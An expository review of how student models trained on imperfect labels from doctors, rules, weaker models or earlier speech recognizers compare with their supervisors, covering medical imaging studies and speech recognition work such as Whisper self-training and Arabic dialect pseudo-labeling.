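Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a model at Google on more than 1.6 million such photographs, with grades from a screening network and from ophthalmologists. They tested it on 1,813 new photographs that three retina specialists had graded by adjudication.

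The table covers detection of moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of those cases found, and specificity is the share of other cases correctly cleared.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist, before discussion | 74–82% | 99% |
| Each of three ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| Majority of the specialists, before discussion | 88% | 99% |
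| Model | 97% | 92% |

The model missed 6 of the 210 diseased cases and raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' majority decision missed 34 cases and raised 31 false alarms. Krause and colleagues had set the model's threshold to miss few cases, as is appropriate for screening, so its higher sensitivity alone doesn't make it better. After comparing performance across thresholds, they judged the model to be about as good as individual doctors.

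The model matched individual doctors, but they may not have been its own supervisors, since the paper doesn't say whether the three ophthalmologists in the test had labeled any training photographs. The team also used 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose the model's settings, so the model benefited indirectly from better labels. Nobody adjudicated the full training set, so there is no strong ceiling and PGR can't be calculated.

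The ophthalmologists' misses were nearly independent of one another. If they had been fully independent, the majority would have found about 85% of the diseased cases, and it found 84%. The reference could still hide some shared errors, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. Any mistake that all three specialists made at first stayed in the reference.

The same study shows that a weaker reference can hide a model's improvement. The team measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the model's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote. The vote had graded 58 of 125 mild cases as healthy, so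 a model that correctly detected the small signs of early disease in those cases was marked wrong.

### Learning which doctor said what

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of photographs to study how a student should learn from many doctors. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55% of the time, and a doctor who saw a photograph again repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time. The team gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 most active doctors, plus one for all the others, and then learned how much weight each output should get. The usual approach is to train on the average of the doctors' grades.

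The test set again had grades adjudicated by three specialists. The team also removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had graded test photographs, which addresses the objection that the same readers graded both sets. Training on average grades gave an error rate of 23.8% on the five-point scale. Separate outputs with equal weights reduced this to 21.9%, and learned weights reduced it to 20.6%. Letting the weights vary between photographs did not lower it further.

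The student did better because each label was linked to the doctor who gave it, which let the student give less weight to unreliable doctors. But the paper doesn't score the individual doctors against the adjudicated grades, so we don't know whether the student surpassed them.

Guan and colleagues also estimated how much information an unreliable label carries. With ten possible answers, a label that is right 20% of the time carries about 2% as much information as a correct one, so 60,000 such labels should be equivalent to about 1,150 correct ones. In a test on handwritten digits, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on the 60,000 unreliable ones. The estimate holds only for random errors.

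### Cell nuclei marked by medical students

For some tasks, even single-expert labels are too expensive. In *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) had 32 medical students and graduates and 7 pathologists mark cell nuclei on slides of breast cancer. They collected more than 220,000 marks. For some areas, these included uncorrected marks from several people. Software estimated each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement and combined the non-pathologists' marks into one set of labels and the pathologists' marks into a reference set.

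The non-pathologists' combined labels had an AUC of 0.93 when nuclei were weighted equally and 0.75 when cell types were. The labels were reliable for common, distinctive cells and much less reliable for rare ones. In simulations, accuracy rose as more people labeled each area, up to six, and then leveled off, which suggests that the group shared the remaining errors. A student model trained on these labels would probably reproduce those errors.

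The team also ran a small test comparing a student neural network with the rough labels it was trained on. To make the labels, simple image-processing software outlined the nuclei, then mostly classified each one by the tissue around it, so that a nucleus in a tumor region counted as a tumor cell. The network located nuclei better than the software had but classified them worse overall, scoring 0.53 against 0.68 for labels taken directly from the tissue regions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

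The network did better on immune cells scattered through connective tissue, finding 97% of them compared with 77% for the region labels. The region rule mislabels any cell that is unusual for its surroundings, and the network could correct this by using the cell's own appearance. However, the network received only small tiles of the slide, while the region labels were based on a wider view. The comparison of locations is also biased in the network's favor, because the people who made the reference marks could accept the network's outlines with one click.

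### Rules that read doctors' reports

Radiologists usually write a report on each scan, and a program can turn these reports into training labels. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, had clinicians write simple rules for doing so:

1. Each rule reads a report and either gives a label or abstains. For example, a rule might label a report "abnormal" if it contains a word beginning with "pneumo".
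2. A statistical model estimates the accuracy of each rule from how often the rules agree and conflict, without using correct labels. It combines their outputs into one soft label per report.
3. A neural network trains on the soft labels. It receives only the scan, so it can later work on scans that have no report.

The team applied this to chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head CT scans and recordings of brain waves. The rules for each task took less than a day of clinicians' time. On average, the students' AUC was 3.75 percentage points below that of networks trained on full hand-labeled datasets and 8.5 points above that of those trained on a tenth of the hand labels. The students were statistically indistinguishable from the networks trained on full hand-labeled datasets for chest X-rays and head CT, but significantly worse for knee X-rays and brain waves.

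The students had ten times as many examples, so their 8.5-point advantage shows the value of cheap labels in bulk. It doesn't show that the rules were as accurate as doctors. The hand labels were also an imperfect ceiling. The chest X-ray labels came from a single radiologist. The head CT labels came from one person's reading of each report, so they would repeat any mistakes in the reports.

The chest X-ray test was more independent because two radiologists labeled its 533 images by consensus. But Dunnmon and colleagues did not score the rules on those images, so it is unknown whether the students outperformed the rules.

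*CheXpert* (2019) describes a program that labels chest X-rays automatically by detecting 14 kinds of observation in their radiology reports. It also records when a report is uncertain about an observation. The dataset contains 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. For the test set, five radiologists labeled 500 studies by consensus, and three others provided a human baseline. The test labels therefore did not come from the reports, as the training labels did.

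That separation matters because a report can differ from the image it describes. For instance, a doctor may leave out a finding that the patient's physician already knows about. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found that radiologists miss conditions visible on the X-ray when they label from the report alone. Its program learned to predict the image's labels from the report's text, and on the CheXpert test set its average F1 score was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of radiologists labeling the reports. The F1 score combines the share of conditions found with the share of detections that are right.

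Some of the errors come from the reports themselves, so reading the reports better wouldn't remove them all. But many of those errors are predictable. Some findings in a report raise or lower the odds that the image shows another condition, and the program could learn such links. The paper hypothesizes that its labels would train better image models.

### Errors in the outlines of organs and tumors

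Surgeons and researchers often need the outline of an organ or tumor, but readers rarely draw the same outline twice. To measure how errors in outlines affect student models, researchers have trained the models on deliberately corrupted copies of good outlines and tested them on uncorrupted ones, so that the test set doesn't share the readers' mistakes.

Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, used liver outlines from CT scans. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. They damaged the training outlines in three ways, in each case until the average Dice score with the original was 0.85. These are the results for U-Net, a standard network for medical images:

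| Damage to the training outlines | Score of the outlines | Score of the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.913 | – |
| Randomly flipped pixels | 0.85 | 0.918 | 1.1 |
| Jagged edges | 0.85 | 0.806 | −0.7 |
| Edges pushed in or out, as in careless drawing | 0.85 | 0.752 | −1.5 |

The student completely removed the flipped-pixel errors, but when trained on carelessly drawn boundaries, it was much less accurate than its own training labels. Two other networks showed the same pattern. This is surprising because the team moved boundary points inward and outward at random, with no average bias in either direction. Random errors therefore don't always cancel out when they shift whole stretches of a boundary together.

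Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, found that students tolerated random boundary errors much better. They distorted the outlines of brain tumors on MRI scans and measured the drop in Dice score relative to training on good outlines. Even unrealistically large random warps reduced the score by only 4% to 6%. One likely reason for the difference is that their software applied a new warp each time the network saw an image, so the network could average many versions of the same outline, whereas a real reader usually draws only one.

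Consistent errors lowered scores more. Shifting every outline by 5 pixels in the same way lowered them by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered them by about 53% for three of the four training methods. The drop was only 27% for the fourth method, which also trained the model to turn images of diseased brains into healthy ones and the reverse. That task requires separating tumor from healthy tissue without any outlines, so it gave the student a way to learn the difference that the shifted labels couldn't affect.

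Removing the left half of every tumor from the training outlines was a consistent error, but it lowered scores by only 5% to 8%, less than expected. A halved outline has a Dice score of about 0.67 with the full one, so the students probably surpassed their labels. This may be because the left half of a tumor looks much like the right half, which makes the error hard for a network to copy. The harm again depends on whether the student can learn the pattern, and a shift may be easier to learn than a rule that requires finding the tumor's midline.

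A few good labels can help when a student model has learned a consistent error. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) notes that correcting such a bias without any reference is almost impossible, but proves that a small set of carefully drawn outlines is enough to correct it under the paper's own model of boundary errors.

### When another model labels the scans

Developers can also replace the human reader with a general medical model. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP to label tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions for smaller image classifiers. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers. As a control, the team randomly changed some correct labels until the error rate matched BiomedCLIP's.

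The table gives the students' AUC. Each student in the last two columns trained on 100 correct labels plus thousands of labels of the kind shown.

| Images | 100 correct labels only | Plus BiomedCLIP's labels | Plus labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

On tissue slides, BiomedCLIP's AUC was 0.84. When its labels dominated training, students of six different designs scored between 0.84 and 0.87 and mostly copied its errors. The DINO students clearly surpassed AlexNet, but their features already separated the relevant classes. The students here had been pretrained on everyday photographs or not at all, and a student pretrained on tissue slides might have done better.

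Random errors were worse than BiomedCLIP's on chest X-rays because most of the conditions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition and 28% of labels flip at random, about 14 true cases keep their label and about 274 healthy patients gain a false one. BiomedCLIP only judged whether each X-ray looked abnormal, and the team used that judgment as the label for every condition. The judgment was crude but carried some information about most conditions. For the category "no finding", however, it was backwards, and a student trained mainly on these labels had an AUC of 0.28, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

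Adding a weak model's labels can hurt a student that already has even a small number of expert labels. Adding 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels for tissue slides raised the student's AUC from 0.58 to 0.85 when it had 10 correct labels, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87 when it had 5,000. Xu and colleagues recommend using the weak labels only if a student trained on the correct ones alone scores below the labeling model. This rule correctly predicted whether the weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 comparisons.

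Two other studies report that students surpassed the model that labeled their data. In *Weak-to-strong generalization enables fully automated training of multi-head mask-RCNN model*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Segment Anything Model to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brains. After software had removed obvious errors, the outlines scored 74.7% on a combined measure of detection and outlining. A student given the same two stains scored 76.0%, and a modified student given eight stains scored 76.7%. The scores were measured against human annotations of 100 image tiles from the side of the brain not used for training.

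More than half of this gain came without extra stains, so better access to the tissue doesn't explain all of it. The gain is small, though, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The "strong" student was also a standard network specialized for this task, while its "weak" supervisor had learned from more than a billion masks. Bai and colleagues pasted nuclei over one another to imitate overlaps, and they call this data augmentation a crucial link in their method. But the two-stain student scored 75.9% with it and 76.0% without it.

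The second study applied the Noisy Student method to bleeding in head CT scans. According to the review *AI-Based Approaches for the Identification and Quantification of Traumatic Brain Injury*, Lin and Yuh trained a teacher on a small set of scans with hand-drawn labels, then used it to label a much larger collection for training a student. On scans from an outside dataset, the student's AUC was 0.939, compared with 0.907 for the teacher. This independent test is good evidence that the student improved on its teacher. However, the student had the same design as the teacher, started from the teacher's weights and also trained on the hand-drawn labels, so the study supports self-training but does not test weak labels alone.

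### Mistakes that affect some patients more than others

Readers may also make more mistakes with some groups of patients. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls systematic errors that differ between groups "label bias" and warns that networks are sensitive to even modest amounts of it.

Training can make such a bias worse. Suppose readers miss a disease in 20% of the patients who have it in one group and 60% in another. If the student can distinguish the groups by their images, it learns that most diseased patients in the second group are labeled "healthy". Because it chooses the more likely label, it misses every case in the second group and finds every case in the first. If it can't distinguish the groups and they are the same size, 60% of all diseased patients are labeled correctly, and the student can learn to find the disease in both groups.

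An average score can hide this if the second group is small, and if the same readers labeled the test set, most of the student's misses would look correct. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes measures that estimate the direction in which the outlines err for each group, without knowing the bias in advance. Biopsies or later diagnoses would be a more independent check, unless doctors also order fewer of them for the group they underdiagnose.

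## Speech recognizers trained on imperfect transcripts

People who know a language can usually agree on what was said in a recording, so researchers can check a speech recognizer's transcripts word by word. The standard score is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please close the front door" and the transcript reads "please close a front", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Inserted words can push the WER above 100%.

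Speech is also useful for testing weak supervision because unlabeled audio is plentiful and a recognizer can use its knowledge of the language as well as the sound. For example, knowledge of English can help a student model detect the error in the label "please clothes the front door". But the same knowledge can lead a model to write fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

### Self-training with a language model

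Speech researchers were measuring the recovered share of a gap before the measure was called PGR. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) trained recognizers on 100 hours of clear speech with true transcripts, used them to label another 360 hours, and trained a new student recognizer on both sets. On clear test speech, the WER fell from 14.9% to 9.6%. Training on true transcripts for all 460 hours gave 8.0%, so the student recovered 76% of the gap.

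A language model trained on the text of books helped produce the labels, however. It scored how plausible each sequence of words was, and the software chose transcripts that fit both the sound and the language. In a separate comparison, a student trained on labels that one recognizer produced without the language model had a WER of 12.3%, against 14.0% for the recognizer. With labels improved by the language model, the student reached 9.6%, so the language model contributed about three-fifths of the total improvement.

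That student still did worse than the complete labeling system, which scored 7.8% on the same recordings. In Kahn and colleagues' main experiments, a student trained on one recognizer's labels outperformed the system, scoring 5.8%, when it could also use the language model.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted the Noisy Student method from image classification. They used the 960 hours of audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech, a standard dataset:

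1. Train a recognizer on 100 hours of clear speech with true transcripts. During training, hide random stretches of time and bands of frequencies in the audio.
2. Combine the recognizer with a language model and transcribe the other 860 hours from undistorted audio.
3. Give each transcript a confidence score, adjusted for its length, and discard those below a cutoff.
4. Train a new recognizer on the true transcripts and the remaining machine-made ones, again hiding parts of the audio.
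5. Use the new recognizer as the next labeler. Lower the cutoff each time, until the last round keeps every transcript, and hide longer stretches of audio in later rounds.

The paper plots the errors for each round but gives exact figures only for the start and the fourth round, the best of five. The ceilings below come from *SpecAugment* (2019), in which Park, Chan and colleagues trained the same network on true transcripts for all 960 hours. All of these figures were measured without a language model at test time.

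| Training | WER, clear speech | WER, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|
| True transcripts for 100 hours | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| After four rounds of self-training | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| True transcripts for 960 hours, 7 days of training | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| True transcripts for 960 hours, 24 days of training | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Self-training recovered 37% of the gap to the longer-trained ceiling on clear speech (1.0/2.7) and 73% on difficult speech (7.4/10.1). With the shorter-trained ceiling, the figures are 43% and 80%. Each round of self-training took 10 days, so a fair figure probably lies in between. The share was likely larger on difficult speech because the 100 transcribed hours contained only clear speech, while 500 of the unlabeled hours were difficult.

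These shares overstate what a student could learn from a weaker recognizer alone, because the language model improved the labels and every student also trained on the true transcripts. *Contrastive Semi-supervised Learning for ASR* (2021) used only one hour of true transcripts. After two rounds of labeling, its method closed about 80% of the gap to a model trained on 650 transcribed hours of social media video.

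Larger students needed pretraining to benefit from their size. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained networks with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters on LibriSpeech's true transcripts. Without pretraining, the larger network had a higher word error rate (WER) on difficult speech (5.6% against 4.8%). After self-supervised pretraining on unlabeled audio, it had a lower one (3.3% against 4.5%). Rounds of self-training reduced the larger network's WER further, to 2.8%. In one of these rounds, a 0.6-billion-parameter model labeled audio for the 1-billion-parameter one. So the pseudo-labels helped even though the network had already learned from the same collection of audio in pretraining.

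### Whisper and transcripts from the web

OpenAI trained its speech recognizer Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio and the transcripts that came with it (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). People had written many of these transcripts, but earlier speech recognizers had produced others, which the team tried to remove.

Many recognizers leave out punctuation, capital letters and paragraph breaks. A student can easily learn these omissions because they appear throughout a recognizer's transcripts. Earlier work on translation had found that mixing human and machine-made training text can seriously harm performance. The team therefore discarded transcripts with signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. After training a first model, they ranked the data sources by error rate and size and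 inspected the worst by hand. They found more machine-made captions, along with transcripts that covered only part of the audio or didn't line up with it.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. One service gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its WER was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The four purely human services were only a fraction of a point better than Whisper. This is good evidence of near-human accuracy in English on such recordings, but it doesn't show whether Whisper surpassed its supervisors, because unknown people, not these professionals, wrote the web transcripts it was trained on.

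WER can also penalize harmless differences in style. On several datasets, standardizing spelling and formatting before scoring cut Whisper's WER by up to half. Whisper's developers based the standardizing rules on the model's own output, and they warn that the rules could favor Whisper.

### Large-v3 learns from large-v2

OpenAI removed other systems' transcripts from Whisper's training data but later added transcripts made by Whisper itself. According to its model card, Whisper large-v3 was trained on 1 million hours of audio with web transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2. It made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 in languages where its error rate is below 60% on two standard test sets.

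A student thus surpassed the model that had transcribed four-fifths of its training data. But large-v3 has almost the same architecture as large-v2, so it wasn't a stronger student. It also trained on more web transcripts than the original Whisper models and received more detailed audio input. The card reports no version trained without the pseudo-labels and none trained on true transcripts of the same 4 million hours, so we can't tell how much the pseudo-labels contributed or calculate PGR.

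Whisper's transcripts have also been used to train smaller models through ordinary distillation. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) trained a student on transcripts from large-v2. The student keeps large-v2's audio encoder but has only two decoder layers.

### Arabic dialects with little transcribed speech

In *GigaSpeech 3*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner result from recognizers they built for five Arabic dialects, which have few transcripts. For each dialect, they pretrained a labeler on thousands of hours of unlabeled audio and then trained it on 50 to 60 hours of human-transcribed audio. The labeler transcribed web audio for a student that started from random weights and never trained on the human transcripts. The test recordings came from separate web channels.

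| Dialect | Trained on human transcripts only | Labeler, with pretraining | Student | Hours of pseudo-labeled audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 53.5% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 11,461 |
| Egyptian | 43.9% | 31.8% | 29.3% | 8,533 |
| Iraqi | 42.5% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 10,162 |
| Saudi | 13.2% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 4,512 |
| Syrian | 58.9% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 4,361 |

All five students beat their labelers, by an average of 2.1 points. They had less prior knowledge than the labelers, so the gain can't come from better pretraining. More likely, some of the labelers' errors were inconsistent across thousands of hours of audio and averaged out. The team also removed doubtful transcripts. It repeated the filtering and labeling four times, but only for Saudi and Syrian Arabic, because the procedure needs a fairly accurate labeler to start with.

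Nobody has true transcripts for this much dialect audio, so this experiment also can't compare the students with a model trained on true transcripts. The students did better than their supervisors, but it is unclear how much more they could have improved.

### Four labelers and one student

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled weak-to-strong experiment. Four sizes of Whisper transcribed 54 hours of telephone calls to banks. The student combined a pretrained audio encoder with a 1-billion-parameter language model and had trained only on audiobooks, so its initial word error rate (WER) on the calls was 66%. Training on true transcripts of the calls lowered its WER to 10.3%, which shows that it could become more accurate than any of the four Whisper models.

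Ordinary training on the pseudo-labels failed. All four students ended up with a higher WER than their labels. The team then used the same labels as a source of rewards:

1. The student writes four transcripts of a recording, with some randomness.
2. Each transcript earns a reward of 1 minus its WER, measured against the pseudo-label.
3. Training makes transcripts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

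Suppose a customer says "loan" but the label is "lawn". If all four of the student's transcripts contain "loan", they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out when training compares each transcript with their average. The student can learn the mistake only if it writes "lawn" in at least one of them. Before this training, a given labeling error appeared in only 10% to 30% of the student's transcripts.

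The table gives WER, with the implied PGR in brackets. Each method has its own ceiling, which is 10.3% WER for ordinary training on true transcripts and 10.8% for training with rewards based on them.

| Labeler | Pseudo-labels | Ordinary training | Labels as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% (−35%) | 14.1% (79%) |
| Whisper Small | 17.2% | 20.2% (−43%) | 12.7% (70%) |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6% | 18.1% (−24%) | 12.6% (69%) |
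| Whisper Large-v3 | 14.6% | 17.2% (−60%) | 12.2% (64%) |

These PGRs are approximate because the team scored the labels on the training calls and the students on other calls. If the test calls were harder, the students did better relative to their labelers than the table suggests. This doesn't affect the difference between the two training methods.

The student reproduced nearly all of the labels' errors with ordinary training. When trained with rewards instead, it reproduced 68% of the errors in labels that contained a single error and 27% in labels that contained more than ten. (The paper's abstract includes only the 27% figure.) Ordinary training followed by rewards was much worse than rewards alone, at 22.8% with Whisper Tiny's labels. After the ordinary training, the errors appeared in more than 95% of the student's own transcripts, so the rewards could no longer filter them out.

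The amount of audio may explain why the Arabic students beat their labelers with ordinary training and these students did not. Kumar and colleagues made five training passes over 54 hours of audio, which gave a large model many chances to memorize individual mistakes. The Arabic students each had at least 4,000 hours.

Training with rewards works only if the student can already produce roughly the right answer. An English-trained student asked to transcribe Hindi or Hebrew wrote English-like approximations in Latin letters. All its attempts were so far from the label that comparing them taught it little about transcription. It first needed ordinary training on the pseudo-labels to learn the script.

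### Repeated, invented and missing words

Recognizers that write text piece by piece can get stuck repeating a phrase or stop before the speaker does. Both mistakes are easy to detect without a correct transcript. Kahn and colleagues discarded transcripts that repeated the same sequence too often or never reached a proper ending, along with those to which the labeler gave low confidence scores. Dropping about a tenth of the data worked best on clear speech, while dropping 60% worked best on difficult speech, where it reduced the WER by 22.7% compared with no filtering. Stricter filters improved the labels but left too little audio to train on.

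Invented text is harder to remove when the labeler learned it from its own training data. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many web transcripts include names that the audio doesn't reveal. Radford and colleagues stopped this by training Whisper briefly on transcripts without speaker labels. Whisper also sometimes writes stock phrases that nobody spoke, such as the French subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada". These errors are systematic, so a student trained on its transcripts would probably learn them.

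*Granary*, a collection from NVIDIA, uses several filters against such errors. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, had Whisper large-v3 transcribe most of about a million hours of audio in 25 European languages, and kept 643,000 hours:

- A speech detector first finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, which reduces both invented text during silence and transcripts that break off early.
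- Whisper identifies the language before transcribing, and the software discards recordings in the wrong language.
- Further checks discard repeated phrases, implausibly long words and phrases from a list of Whisper's common inventions.
- A last check discards transcripts with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio.

The list of invented phrases includes "Thank you very much", which people also say, so this filter may remove some correct transcripts. In a test on English speeches from the European Parliament, a recognizer trained on 14,000 filtered hours had an average WER of 12.6% on a set of English benchmarks, against 12.7% for one trained on 23,500 hours from an older collection. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in training data as about 50%, but these figures give 40%. Whisper large-v3 had labeled both collections, so the comparison can't reveal errors that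 survived in both. The student was less than a tenth of Whisper's size, and the paper doesn't compare their scores.

Some methods train on noisy transcripts instead of discarding them at the start. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, first trained on all 90,000 hours of a noisy Japanese collection, then continued on a filtered part of it. The second step reduced character errors by up to 6.4% without adding new recordings. Gao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WST*, changed the training objective to allow for mistakes in the transcripts, and report that performance held up with transcript error rates as high as 70%.

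A filter based on confidence can accept transcripts with missing words. In the fourth round of self-training, Park and colleagues found that their recognizer had given a high score to its own blank transcript of a long recording. Checking the number of characters per second should catch this error. Repeated labeling can spread such errors, but the experiments here give little evidence of outright collapse over several rounds. Park and colleagues' fifth round was no better than the fourth, and the four rounds on Saudi and Syrian Arabic continued to help. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which training did collapse after researchers replaced single transcripts with soft labels.

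### Accents the labeler handles badly

A labeler that transcribes an accent poorly tends to make the same substitutions for many speakers, sometimes with high confidence. In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied this with English speech in ten African accents. Training Whisper Tiny on pseudo-labels reduced its average word error rate (WER) from 106.5% to 89.3%. Keeping only confident labels lowered it slightly further, to 88.7%. With the larger Whisper Small, the same filtering raised the WER from 47.2% to 48.8%.

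Their alternative estimates the effect of the bad labels from accents for which true transcripts exist. They train one copy of the model on the true transcripts and another on pseudo-labels for the same recordings, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. This difference is the correction. They add a scaled version of it to the weights of a model trained on pseudo-labels for the new accents:

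corrected weights = pseudo-label weights + *λ* × (true-transcript weights − pseudo-label weights, both from the other accents)

The correction lowered Whisper Tiny's average WER to 57.7%. Four-fifths of that improvement came from four accents on which the WER had been above 100%, which is possible only if the model inserts words. The correction may therefore have worked mainly by stopping the model from inserting words that weren't spoken, and less by improving its recognition of accented speech. Whisper Small, which started with a much lower average WER, improved only from 47.2% to 45.0%.

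Using a better labeler can reduce errors more than training a student on its labels. In Syrian Arabic, pretraining the labeler on unlabeled audio in the dialect removed about three-quarters of its errors. A student trained on its labels then improved on it by less than a point.
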